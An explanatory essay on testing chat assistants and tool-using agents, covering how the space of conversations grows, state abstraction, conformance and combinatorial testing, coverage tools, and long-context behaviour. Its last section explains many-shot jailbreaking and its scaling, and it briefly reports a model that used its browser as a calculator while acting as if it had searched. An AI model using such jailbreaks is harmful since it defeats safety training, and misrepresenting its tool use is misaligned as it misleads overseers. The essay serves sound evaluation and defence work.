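# Testing multi-turn conversations and agent runs: growth of the test space and the limits of step-level evidence

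## What a step test checks and what it is used to claim

A language model is a program that takes text as input and produces a continuation of it. A chat assistant lets people exchange messages with such a model. An agent connects the model to tools, such as a database or a payment system, so that its outputs can change things outside the conversation. Developers test both for mistakes and harmful behaviour before release, and the easiest way is to set up one situation and judge the model's next output. But customers use these systems over whole conversations, and an agent may act hundreds of times before it reports back, so developers often have evidence about single outputs and want to make claims about long sequences of them. Whether the evidence supports those claims depends partly on counting and probability, and partly on how models behave late in long conversations, which only experiments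 can show.

### The loop

A model normally retains nothing between outputs, so a surrounding program, called the harness, keeps the record and sends it back to the model each time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles an input from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message. The model then outputs either a reply for the user or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the input and queries the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a reply. When the user writes again, the harness sends the new message along with everything that came before it, including tool calls.

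Each input therefore begins with the entire previous input. A remark in a customer's opening message is still part of the input nine messages later, when the model requests a payment.

In an invented example, a shop runs a customer-service agent that handles only refunds. Its designers sort customer messages into 20 kinds, such as a refund request, an order number, a complaint about the courier, or a threat to post a bad review. The agent has 8 tools: look up an order, look up a customer, verify an identity, read the refund policy, check a payment, issue a refund, send a confirmation, and transfer the customer to a human. A conversation ends after at most 10 turns. Under the shop's policy, the agent must verify the customer's identity before any refund and transfer any request above $100 to a human. This system is small even by research standards. The retail part of *τ-bench* (Yao et al.,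 2024), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that simulates customer service, has 15 tools, 7 of which can change the database, according to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools.

Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and gives the order number. The agent looks up the order, which cost $60, and asks for the e-mail address on the account. She sends it. The agent verifies her identity, reads the refund policy, issues the refund and tells her the money is on its way.

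A *step* is one model output, either a reply or a tool call, together with any result the tool returns. The kettle conversation has six steps. A *turn* is one user message, the reply to it and any tool calls in between. The kettle conversation has two turns, one of two steps and one of four. The *history* at a given step is everything in the model's context, or input, before that step. When the agent issues the refund at step five, the history consists of the instructions, the tool descriptions, two customer messages, one reply and three tool calls with their results. The *trajectory* is the complete sequence of messages, actions and results, and the *horizon* is the number of steps in it, here six.

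Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, write a trajectory as n turns, where turn i consists of a user message, kᵢ tool calls with their results, and a reply. The horizon counts every tool call and reply, so it equals (k₁ + 1) + (k₂ + 1) + … + (kₙ + 1). For the kettle example, that gives (1 + 1) + (3 + 1) = 6. They leave out the model's private reasoning because most deployed agents do not expose it. In Codex, however, the harness feeds that reasoning back to the model along with the tool results, so an outside tester who records only the visible messages cannot rebuild the history exactly.

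The history can also differ from the trajectory when a conversation gets long. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text for one query. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. The trajectory still contains every original message, but the history at the next step is the shorter version.

### Three ways to test the refund agent

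The simplest test sends one message, such as "Can I return a kettle after 40 days?", and compares the answer with the shop's policy. It takes one query to the model. It tests how the model responds to an opening message, but not what the agent does later in the conversation.

A step-level test also supplies a history. The tester writes or records a conversation in which a customer fails the identity check, claims to be the shop's manager and asks for $140. The model produces the next step, and the tester checks whether it is a payment or a transfer to a human. This too takes one query, though a longer one, and it needs no working payment system, because the tester can read the requested tool call without running it. The tester sees one decision in one situation. The model under test usually did not write the replies or choose the tool calls in the history.

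Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, built tests of this sort from 157 recorded agent runs in which a risk arose in ordinary use, without an attacker. They cut each run at the point where the risk first appears, and cut 54 of them again just before the agent acts on it. After adding edited versions of these scenarios, they had 20 models write the next thought and action, and a panel of language models judged the results. Because the history is fixed, they could change one detail and keep the rest the same. When they rewrote scenarios so that nobody could review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of the originally safe cases became unsafe. This effect would be hard to isolate by comparing whole conversations, which would also differ for other reasons.

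Practitioners rely heavily on such tests. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, reports in *Evaluating Deep Agents* (2025) that about half of its own test cases are single-step. It compares them to unit tests, which check single components of a program. It also says that regressions, faults introduced by a new version, often occur at individual decisions rather than across whole runs, but gives no figures for this.

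A trajectory-level test starts the system and lets it run to the end. It requires someone to play the customer, tools whose state changes as the agent uses them, and a way to grade the whole run. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer from instructions that the agent never receives. These instructions specify identity, intent and preferences in enough detail that the policy permits only one outcome, and the grader compares the final state of the database with that outcome. Yao and colleagues point out that a correct final state does not prove that the conversation was correct, because the agent may have processed a return without the explicit confirmation that the policy requires. A trajectory-level test checks only the parts of the trajectory that its grader reads. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* has a worked example similar to the refund agent, with graders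 that check more of the run, including the final ticket and refund records, the identity check, a refund of at most 100, the confirmation, the tone of the replies and a limit of 10 turns.

Simulating the customer is difficult. If the tester scripts the customer's messages in advance and the agent departs from the expected path, the next scripted message may make no sense. LangChain's engineers therefore check the agent's output after each turn and end the test as a failure if it is not what they expected, so they never observe what the agent would have done next. A language model playing the customer can adapt, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) documents differences between how human and simulated customers behave on τ-bench.

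Running a whole trajectory also costs more than testing a single step. A trajectory of ten steps takes ten queries, each longer than the last. If every step adds the same amount of text, the ten queries together send 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units, while a step-level test of the tenth step sends 10. Reusing computation from earlier queries narrows the gap but does not remove it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or a little under $2 a run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of evaluating one agent on eight benchmarks from that leaderboard at roughly $800. Long software tasks cost more. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over a benchmark of such tasks costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. Because a model's outputs vary from run to run, a tester who wants a dependable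 result for each task has to pay for several passes.

### From passed tests to a claim about conversations

Suppose the refund agent passes nearly all of 2,000 step-level tests. The shop wants to know how often a real conversation will end in a wrong payment. The natural inference is that an agent that passes its step tests will rarely fail over a whole trajectory.

OpenAI uses similar reasoning on a large scale to forecast how a model will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one after a user message, had a newer model write the next response, and graded only that response. Over three releases and 60 comparisons, the forecast rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, with the rates measured in real use. This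 correlation makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, repeating the previous model's rates gave about as good a forecast overall, and the simulation did better mainly where rates had changed by half or more. In one case the simulation's forecast was far too low. GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had run a search, 21 times as often as predicted.

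The graders in this study looked at one reply per conversation, both before and after release. An accurate forecast therefore predicts the share of *replies* that misbehave, which differs from the share of *conversations* that go wrong. Williams and colleagues call the method a "single-turn approximation" that may miss how user and model adapt to each other, although simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early trials. Tool use is hard to test even within one turn, because an agent's tool calls depend on files and services outside the conversation, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The team instead had another language model simulate the tool results, with access to the original conversation and the matching version of the code.

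To get from step tests to the shop's claim about whole conversations, one needs five premises.

1. *Histories fall into a manageable number of classes within which the system behaves alike.* The refund agent can meet far more histories than anyone could test one by one. The tester has to treat, say, every conversation in which a customer has failed the identity check and asks again as a single case, and let a few tests stand for all of them.
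2. *The growth of the context does not itself change behaviour.* An agent that declines to pay out $140 in the second turn will also decline in the ninth, when the input is several times as long, provided that nothing relevant to the refund has changed.
3. *Tests use histories as often as the system reaches them.* If one step in ten of the agent's real work follows a failed identity check, then one test in ten should start from such a history, or the tester should weight the results to match.
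4. *Step failure rates combine into a trajectory rate in a known way.* Given one wrong step in 500, the tester has a rule for working out how many six-step conversations contain a wrong step.
5. *Every failing trajectory contains a step that a step test would fail.* No conversation goes wrong through a series of steps each of which the tester would have passed, a possibility that OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) raises about the company's own long-running model.

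Together, the premises let the tester calculate a failure rate for real use. Let p₁, p₂, … be the failure rates measured in each class of histories, and w₁, w₂, … the shares of real steps in each class. The failure rate per step in real use is then w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, provided that the classes are sound, length makes no difference and the weights are right. The combination rule converts this into a rate per conversation. The premise that every failing trajectory contains a failing step ensures that the calculation misses no failures.

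### Typical users and any user

When the shop claims that its agent rarely fails, it may mean that few ordinary customers will run into a failure, or that hardly anyone could cause one by trying. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo, 2024) gives a formula that fits each claim.

For the typical user the formula is an average. It runs over users U, the conversations C that they have with a model M, and the outputs o that result:

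Risk(M) = Σ P(U) · P(C | U, M) · P(o | C, U, M) · Harm(o)

Expected harm is a sum over types of user, conversations and outputs. Each term multiplies how common the type of user is, how likely that user is to have the conversation, how likely the conversation is to produce the output, and how bad the output is. Burden and colleagues consider users who seek harm, but the same sum works for a shop's customers. Nobody can compute it in full, because the number of conversations grows exponentially with their length and nobody has representative data on all the factors.

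The relevant quantity for any user is the length of the shortest series of user messages that leads the model to a given output. But length alone is a poor guide to effort. Burden and colleagues illustrate this with three conversations that end in the same dangerous instructions. One uses a long, inventive piece of fiction, one uses a string of code that few people could write, and one uses two short, ordinary messages. The string of code is the shortest, but the two ordinary messages worry them most because they demand the least of the user. They therefore define a second minimum, based on how much information the user has to supply rather than how much text. Nobody can compute either minimum exactly for a real model because there are far too many conversations to search.

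A representative sample of conversations can support a claim about typical users without covering everything, but it will probably miss rare events. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of catching it. A claim about any user requires a search by someone who is trying to make the system fail. In the tests that Feng and colleagues run, a second agent plays a hostile user and adapts its messages to what the tested agent does. A single failure refutes the claim, but a search that finds none shows only that this searcher couldn't find one with this much effort.

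Many existing tests neither sample what customers do nor react to the model as an adversary would, because their dialogues are written in advance. According to *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), multi-turn benchmarks typically consist of short dialogues of this kind, commonly three to ten turns long, whereas a real user can persist, rephrase a refused request or claim relevant expertise.

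For the refund agent, this difference affects how much money the shop loses. Suppose that in one conversation in 100,000, a customer happens to use a wording that makes the agent pay out twice. A shop with 50,000 conversations a year can expect this about once every two years and may reasonably ignore it. But a fraudster who finds the wording can use it in every conversation and sell it to others. The calculation above weights each class of histories by how often customers reach it. That is right for typical users but not for a fraudster, who can steer every conversation into the class with the highest failure rate.

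## How many histories there are and when many can be tested as one

The premise that histories fall into a manageable number of classes matters because there can be many histories. If b different things can happen next at every step (b is the *branching factor*), two steps allow b × b trajectories and T steps allow b^T.

A customer of the refund agent can send any of 20 kinds of message at each of 10 turns. That makes 20^10, or about 10^13, possible conversations, and running one per second would take about 320,000 years. The number of possible agent runs grows in the same way. If each of the agent's 8 tools can return 5 kinds of result, such as a success, an empty answer or an error, then each call has 40 possible combinations of tool and result, and a run of 15 calls has 40^15, or about 10^24, variants.

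Each step-level test starts from a history, so the relevant count is the number of possible histories. There are 20^9 possible sequences of customer messages before the tenth turn, 20^8 before the ninth, and so on down to the single empty history before the first. The total is about 5.4 × 10^11, and 95% of these are histories for the tenth turn. Even a suite that tested every history for the first five turns would cover only 168,421 of them, about one in three million.

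Even these numbers are too low, because each kind of message can be worded in many ways and the choices increase as a conversation goes on. *Neo* (Wang, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic tester built at eBay for a chatbot that answers sellers' questions about payouts and held funds. The tester writes one question per round and gives each an intent and a tone. A new question can follow up on any earlier question or open a new topic, so there are i places to attach the question in round i, and n! possible arrangements of n rounds. With |I| intents and |T| tones, the number of different sessions is n! · (|I| · |T|)^n. For the paper's four types of intent and 21 levels of tone, from −10 for angry to +10 for pleased, this gives about 5 × 10^11 sessions of five questions. Wang and colleagues call the formula an upper bound, since practical constraints rule out many combinations.

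### Possible, reachable and likely conversations

A *possible* trajectory is any sequence that a tester could write down from the list of events. A *reachable* trajectory is one that could occur in the deployed system. For example, the payment system cannot report a completed refund before the agent has requested one, so a trajectory with the events in that order is possible but not reachable. Code outside the model can make more trajectories unreachable. If the harness blocks the refund tool until an identity check has succeeded, no reachable trajectory contains a refund without an earlier successful check, whatever the model outputs.

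A *likely* trajectory is one that ordinary customers produce often enough to matter to the shop. Customers send some of the 20 kinds of message more often than others. For example, most send an e-mail address when the agent asks for one. If a typical customer in effect chooses among three messages at each turn, the number of likely trajectories falls to 3^10 = 59,049, which a tester could run in about 16 hours.

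An *effective branching factor* of this kind is 2^H, where H is the entropy of the next message in bits. The entropy is the average of −log₂ p over the possible messages, weighted by each message's probability p. If 20 messages are equally likely, the effective branching factor is 20. If a customer sends the expected message 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 19 at random, it is just under 3.

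That customer could still have any of the 10^13 conversations. In this example, the 59,049 most common ones would make up about 69% of the shop's traffic, and reaching 88% would take about 840,000. Testing only the most common conversations leaves out a good deal of ordinary use, as well as everything a fraudster would try on purpose. Random sampling needs far fewer conversations, because the precision of a sample depends on its size and not on the size of the space.

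### How deep a failure lies

Burden and colleagues measure how hard it is for a user to reach a particular failure, either by the total length of the user's messages or by the information in them. They call the amount of information *conversational complexity* and add it up message by message, given what came before:

CC = K(u₁) + K(u₂ | h₁) + … + K(uₙ | hₙ₋₁)

Here uᵢ is the i-th user message, hᵢ is the conversation up to and including turn i, and K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a text. Because no algorithm can compute K in general, Burden and colleagues replace each term with −log₂ p, where p is the probability that a language model assigns to the message given the conversation before it, so less predictable messages add more bits.

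The three conversations that end in the same dangerous instructions use a long piece of fiction, a string of code and two ordinary messages. As plain text, these take up 2,224, 128 and 504 bits. Estimated with Meta's LLaMA-2, they take up 352, 134 and 115 bits, so the ordinary messages replace the code as the easiest route, though only by a little.

Entropy is built from the same quantity, so complexity can also be interpreted in terms of counting. If the estimating model played the user, it would write a conversation of C bits with probability 2^−C. This is informative for the refund agent's 20 kinds of message. A failure that needs three messages in a row, each with a probability of 1%, has a complexity of about 20 bits, and about one conversation in a million would reach it. For free text, 2^−C does not give the chance of reaching the failure. At 115 bits, the chance of exactly those two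 messages is about 1 in 4 × 10^34, but many other wordings would work equally well, and the measure uses only the easiest one instead of adding up the probabilities of all of them. It can rank failures by the effort they require of a user, but it cannot predict how often they will occur.

Burden and colleagues also applied both measures to about 40,000 conversations, collected by Anthropic, in which people tried to get models to misbehave. The most harmful fifth tended to be longer and more complex than the least harmful fifth, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Length and complexity correlated at 0.949, so in these data complexity added little to a simple count of text. A predictor using only these two measures ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one 82% of the time for a model without safety training, but only 62% of the time for a model trained on human feedback. Guessing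 would score 50%. The weaker result is more relevant because companies deploy models trained on human feedback. The least complex harmful conversation in such a collection gives only an upper limit on the minimum complexity of a harmful conversation, since somebody may still find a simpler one.

### Treating many histories as one state

A *state abstraction* is a rule that assigns every history to a state. The tester then tests a few histories from each state. For the refund agent, a tester might record four yes/no facts: whether the agent has found the order, whether the customer has passed the identity check, whether the amount exceeds $100, and whether the agent has already issued a refund. These give at most 16 states to cover, instead of 5.4 × 10^11 histories.

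The rule is sound if the states have the *Markov property*, which means the next step depends only on the current state. In symbols, P(next step | whole history) = P(next step | current state). If two histories reach the same state but lead to different behaviour, the state leaves out information that affects the next step.

If the tester treats the whole context as the state, the probabilities of the model's next output depend only on the state, because the model receives nothing else. Tool results, however, still depend on databases outside the context. Almost every history also has a different context, so this choice merges almost no histories. To merge more, the tester has to discard details of the context, which is safe only if the model's behaviour does not depend on them.

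Suppose a customer passes the identity check with her own e-mail address and then gives the number of someone else's $60 order. The agent has found the order, the customer has passed the check, the amount is below $100 and there has been no refund, all of which is also true of the kettle conversation. An agent that pays out whenever its context contains a successful identity check will pass every test built from conversations like the kettle one, but it will also pay out on the stranger's order. If one in 200 of the histories in this state has this mismatch between customer and order, ten tests drawn at random from the state have about a 5% chance of including one, while ten handwritten tests about honest customers will include none.

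Adding a fifth fact, whether the verified account owns the order, fixes this and raises the number of states to 32, but the tester first has to think of it. Other details may matter too, such as whether the customer has claimed to be the manager or how long the conversation is, since the length of the context alone can change behaviour. Each further yes/no fact doubles the number of states, and twenty facts give more than a million.

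### What a guarantee requires

Software engineers have a precise theory of this problem for systems simpler than language models. A *finite-state machine* has fixed sets of states and inputs, and its current state and input together determine its output and next state. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) uses the example of a turnstile, which starts locked, unlocks when someone inserts a coin, and then lets one person push through. Two states are *equivalent* if every possible sequence of further inputs produces the same outputs from both. This condition is stricter than behaving alike at the next step, and it would justify testing one history in place of another for the rest of a conversation.

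A test suite is *complete* if only a correct system can pass it. No finite suite is complete without further assumptions. Vaandrager and Melse explain that if the longest test has N inputs, a faulty system can behave correctly for N inputs and go wrong at the next one. The tester therefore has to assume something about the possible faults, usually that a faulty system has at most a certain number of states.

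*Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) shows how to build a complete suite on that assumption. The procedure, now known as the W-method, starts from a machine with n states. The tester collects input sequences that reach each state and then try every input from there, along with a second set, called W, that can tell any two states apart by their outputs. Running every sequence in the first set, followed by every sequence in W, checks each output and identifies the state the machine ended up in. If the other machine in the comparison might have up to m states, the tester inserts every sequence of up to m − n inputs before the sequences in W. Chow proved that two machines that agree on all these tests agree on input sequences of any length.

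The sequences in W are needed because a machine can give the right output and still move to the wrong state. Chow calls this a *transfer error*, as opposed to an *operation error*, where the output itself is wrong. The refund agent would make a transfer error if it correctly told a customer that the identity check had failed and then proceeded as though it had succeeded. A test that ended with the reply would miss this error. Tests that exercise every transition once find all operation errors but can miss transfer errors. When Chow applied his method by hand to a part of a process control system that had five states and four inputs, 48 short tests were enough, and they revealed an ordering error that a suite covering every transition, or even every pair of consecutive transitions, might have missed.

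The number of tests needed for the guarantee depends mainly on the number of extra states, e = m − n. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), it grows in proportion to n² · k^(e+1), where k is the number of inputs, so each extra state multiplies the number of tests by k. For the refund agent, with 16 states and 20 kinds of message, the formula gives the following numbers of tests, up to a constant factor.

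| Extra states | Tests | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,120 | 85 minutes |
| 1 | 102,400 | 28 hours |
| 2 | 2 million | 24 days |
| 3 | 41 million | 1.3 years |
| 16 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^17 years |

The last row shows the effect of one overlooked yes/no fact, such as whether the verified account owns the order, if that fact can be true or false in each of the 16 states.

Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on the number of states with a limit on distance, assuming that every state of the real system lies within k inputs of the end of some standard sequence. The number of states this permits grows exponentially with k, and they proved that several existing methods, including the W-method, already produce test suites that are complete under this weaker assumption. If one more message is always enough to bring the refund agent from a standard conversation into each of the overlooked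 states, the tester needs only the 102,400 tests for one extra state instead of 3 × 10^24. The assumption fails for faults that need a long build-up, which are the faults a tester of long conversations most wants to find.

It is difficult to justify any limit on the number of states for a language model. Chow left the maximum to human judgement, guided by the design at hand, and required that no counters or other variables influence the order of operations. A language model has no design that lists its states, and any detail in its context can influence what it does next. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces and room for 100,000 of them has 50,000^100,000 possible contexts, which is a number with about 470,000 digits. Real hardware keeps the number of states finite, but Peleska (2008) observes that this limit is too large for this kind of testing to be practical. Assuming a small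 limit does not solve the problem, because a model can easily exceed it. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) proves a limit on what any given suite can guarantee. For a specification with 16 states and a suite in which the shortest test that no other test continues has ten messages, a faulty machine with at most (10 + 1) × 16 = 176 states can pass every test. Eight yes/no facts are enough to produce 256 states.

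Chow's theorem applies to deterministic machines, for which one run of each test is enough. But a language model may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next with an identical history.

### Covering the order of events

A tester who gives up the guarantee can still choose tests systematically. In *combinatorial testing*, the tester assumes that a failure depends on a few circumstances occurring together rather than on the whole situation. The tester then needs only enough trajectories to include each small combination of circumstances at least once.

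For conversations, order matters as well. A refund request after a failed identity check differs from a failed identity check after a refund request. With 20 kinds of message, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered triples of different messages. A conversation of ten different messages contains 120 of them, one for each way to pick three of the ten positions, so covering all the triples takes at least 6,840 / 120 = 57 conversations. Covering every ordered group of four takes at least 554. These numbers are tiny beside 10^13 because the number of ordered groups grows with the size of the group, not with the length of the conversation.

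Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing*, worked out how to build sets of tests they call *sequence covering arrays*. Every test contains every event exactly once, and any three events occur in each possible order in at least one test, possibly with other events in between. The same method works for groups of other sizes. Their program generates many random orders, keeps the one that covers the most triples not yet covered, adds the same order reversed, and repeats. Ten events can occur in 3,628,800 orders, but 14 tests cover all the groups of three and 72 cover all the groups of four. Twenty events need 22 and 134 tests, and 80 events need 42 and 264.

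A suite covering triples needs at least six tests, since three events have six possible orders. The 22 tests for 20 events are nearly four times that minimum. If ten-message conversations also required nearly four times their minimum of 57, the shop would need about 200 of them, which is still feasible.

Kuhn and colleagues developed the method for a real system, a laptop with several devices that staff had to connect by hand. The eight steps allowed about 7,000 valid orders. The team started with 12 tests but had to adapt them, because half ran a scan before opening the application that performs it. The adapted tests revealed several faults that a suite covering only pairs would have missed. Order constraints are harder to handle when testing conversations, because the agent's replies can also make a valid order of messages senseless.

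Sequence covering arrays also leave out repetition, since each event occurs only once per test. No such array contains a conversation in which a customer asks for the same refund four times in different words, because all four requests are the same kind of message. *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage* (Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker, 2025) describes later work at NIST, the US standards institute, that extends the idea from single events to ordered combinations of input values.

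For conventional software, there is good evidence that testing combinations of three or four factors is nearly enough. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports on studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two factors caused most failures, and all or nearly all failures involved six or fewer. A two-factor fault appears only when, for example, an altitude is zero and a volume is below 2.2. NIST has not seen a failure that needed more than six factors, though it says there is no guarantee of finding every defect.

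This evidence does not apply to conversations with a language model. It comes from programs whose conditions were written by people, and programmers rarely write a condition with seven parts. A language model computes its output from the whole context, and nobody has written down which parts matter together. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, treats the idea that failures come from small combinations as an assumption and calls predicting behaviour under larger combinations the challenge.

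*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence for language models. The researchers blanked out different subsets of the words in a text, recorded how a model's output changed, and fitted a formula that predicts the output from the remaining words. For movie reviews of several hundred words, the formula needed only about 200 terms, each for a word or a combination of words. When a combination mattered, more than 80% of the smaller combinations formed by removing one word from it also mattered. If events in a conversation behaved like this, then for a failure that needs four events, triples and pairs of those events would have weaker effects that a tester could use to find the failure.

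That justifies only limited optimism. The finding about smaller combinations comes from a small model that classifies reviews and another model that matches images to captions, and neither holds conversations. The important combinations also differ from one text to the next. A formula can predict a model's output well on most variations of a text but miss a rare one on which the model does something harmful.

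The coverage of a combinatorial suite also depends on how the tester divides a situation into factors. *M³-Test* (2026) discusses this choice for its tests of systems that answer questions about images. If the image variant is one factor and the text variant is another, the suite has to include every pairing of the two. Splitting a variant into its type and severity allows a smaller suite but gives a weaker guarantee. Similarly, a tester of the refund agent can treat "an angry customer who claims to be the manager" as one kind of message or as a combination of a tone and a claim. Both suites could achieve full coverage of pairs, but they would contain different conversations.

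### What coverage tools count

Several tools from 2025 and 2026 measure how much of an agent's work a test suite covers. Most count *intents*, the things a user might want. *Coverage-Aware Test Generation for Conversational AI Agents* describes Scenario Studio, which lists an agent's capabilities, tracks which ones its tests have reached, and aims each new round of tests at the rest. Without this guidance, language models tend to keep writing tests about the most prominent topic. On a general support assistant, Scenario Studio's tests covered 86.6% of 127 reference queries, compared with 15.7% for tests from DeepEval, an existing tool.

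An agent is clearly undertested if its tests miss most of its intents, so this is a real gain. But the figure counts queries, not their order or the histories behind them. The assistant handles at least seven families of intent. A suite with one test for each family may still contain none of the 210 ordered triples of different families. Scenario Studio can also remove 31–37% of its scenarios while slightly *raising* its coverage. That helps if the goal is to cover intents. But if some of the removed scenarios reached the same intent as a remaining one through a different history, the suite no longer tests that history, and the coverage figure would not show the loss.

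The Neo tool built by Wang and colleagues goes further and models the state of the dialogue. For each question, it tracks the kind of move (start, follow-up, switch or repeat), the type of intent, the tone, and whether the chatbot's last answer succeeded. Wang and colleagues compared Neo with six human testers, and each side wrote 120 malicious questions. Only mixed attacks, which combine several kinds of pressure in one message, ever broke the chatbot. The human testers wrote 33 mixed attacks and 7 worked (21%), while Neo wrote 24 and 4 worked (17%). The numbers are small, but much of the difference seems to come from Neo dividing its questions evenly among five types of attack, which meant that 96 of its 120 questions were of types that never worked. Neo took about 30 minutes and the human testers about five hours.

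In a second comparison, Neo wrote 36 conversations of five questions and the human testers wrote another 36. Neo covered the topics more evenly, but its chains of follow-up questions were mostly two questions deep, while the human testers more often reached three to five. About 32% of Neo's multi-turn sessions contained an abrupt or unnatural follow-up. Wang and colleagues note that testers can raise the depth setting. Still, a balanced chart of topics and tones would not show how deep the conversations went.

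Other tools measure coverage of structure instead of intents. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) generates tests for systems of cooperating agents until the tests have reached each agent, used each permitted tool, tried restricted tools, and followed each route by which one agent can delegate to another. This resembles the suites that exercise every transition once, and Chow's objection applies to it. A test can reach the refund tool and get the right result without checking whether the agent is in the right state afterwards.

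Tests on both sides of a rule's boundary come closer to the faults that a shop worries about. AgentEval, described in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), builds a graph of an agent's usual workflow from recorded conversations, then writes tests that disturb single steps. In one example, a simulated airline customer asks for the details of a reservation before the conversation has established which one, and the agent passes only if it asks which reservation is meant. *AdaT²* (Muñoz, 2026) extracts policy statements from the agent's own replies and uses each one to write tests in which its condition does or does not hold.

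Muñoz also planted faults in the agents' policies and counted how many the tests detected, which is a more telling measure than coverage. AdaT²'s tests found all eight planted faults in an airline agent but only four of eight in a retail agent. AgentEval, with fewer than a third as many tests, found five and two. *M³-Test* cites research on neural networks in which covering more of a network's internal activity did not reliably find more defects, so it scores a suite by the failures it exposes. Planted faults, however, show only whether a suite catches mistakes that somebody has already imagined. The refund agent's confusion between a verified customer and a verified owner of the order would count only if someone had thought to plant it.

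## How behaviour changes as the context grows

A tester who judges the refund agent on short histories assumes that it will act the same way at the end of long ones if nothing relevant to the refund has changed. The best-known evidence against this assumption comes from a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil and colleagues (2024) filled a model's context with harmful questions, each followed by an invented reply in which an assistant complies, and then added a new harmful question. Models that refused such a question on its own answered it when enough examples came before it. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports that this happened with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta.

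### How the risk grows with the number of examples

To measure the effect, researchers record the probability p that a model assigns to a harmful answer written in advance. As the number of examples n increases, the negative logarithm of p falls along a power law:

−ln p = C · n^(−a)

C is the value at one example, and a determines how quickly the value falls as the number of examples grows. On a log-log plot, the curve is a straight line with slope −a and an intercept that depends on C. The table shows p for invented values of C and a.

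| Examples | C = 8, a = 0.3 | C = 12, a = 0.3 | C = 8, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0006% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 10% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 22% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 1,024 | 37% | 22% | 1.8% |

With C = 8 and a = 0.3, the probability of the harmful answer is 0.03% after one example and 22% after 256. A suite of 2,000 one-example tests would produce 0.7 failures on average, and about half of such suites would produce none. Raising C to 12 greatly lowers the failure rate in one-example tests, but the risk still reaches 22% at about 990 examples. With C at 8, lowering a to 0.1 does not change the one-example results, but it moves the 22% point to about 17 million examples, far more than any context window holds. One-example tests therefore give no information about a, the parameter that matters most for long contexts.

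A tester can still predict the long-context risk from a few shorter contexts. With C = 8 and a = 0.3, the probability is 0.5% at 4 examples and 3.1% at 16, so −ln p is 5.3 and 3.5. The tester can calculate both constants from those two values, and then the 22% probability at 256 examples. The method requires the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold for commercial models, and it assumes that the curve continues beyond the measured range. In published measurements, −ln p is also an average over the word pieces (*tokens*) of one particular answer, so it is related to the chance that the model will comply but doesn't measure it directly.

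### What training does to the curve

Anil and colleagues found that standard safety training increased the number of examples an attacker needed, but the model still gave harmful answers when the prompt contained enough of them. Training a model specifically to respond harmlessly to this attack had the same limitation. In the formula, training raised C while a stayed roughly the same, so it mostly improved the results of short tests.

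Ackerman and Panickssery did change the slope. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on about 4,000 examples that mixed ordinary conversations with attacks that ended in a proper refusal. After this training, adding examples to the prompt no longer made the harmful answer more likely on three of their four test sets. On the fourth, the slope was about half that of the original model protected only by an input filter, which removes the markers that separate speakers so that an attacker's text cannot pass for the assistant's real earlier replies. With 48 examples in the prompt, the most that reliably fitted in the 8,192 tokens they allowed, the original model was highly susceptible and the retrained one almost never complied. They projected that failures on the fourth test set would begin at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens.

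That projection extends a line fitted on at most 48 examples to more than five times that number. The flat slopes come from one small model over the same short range, so they do not show that training can remove the effect at several hundred examples, where Anil and colleagues still found it.

Making a model less responsive to its context can also make it less useful. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary of the original research, reports that adding worked examples to the context improves models' performance on harmless tasks, following the same kind of power law. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore tested whether their model could still learn a new task from examples, and found that it could.

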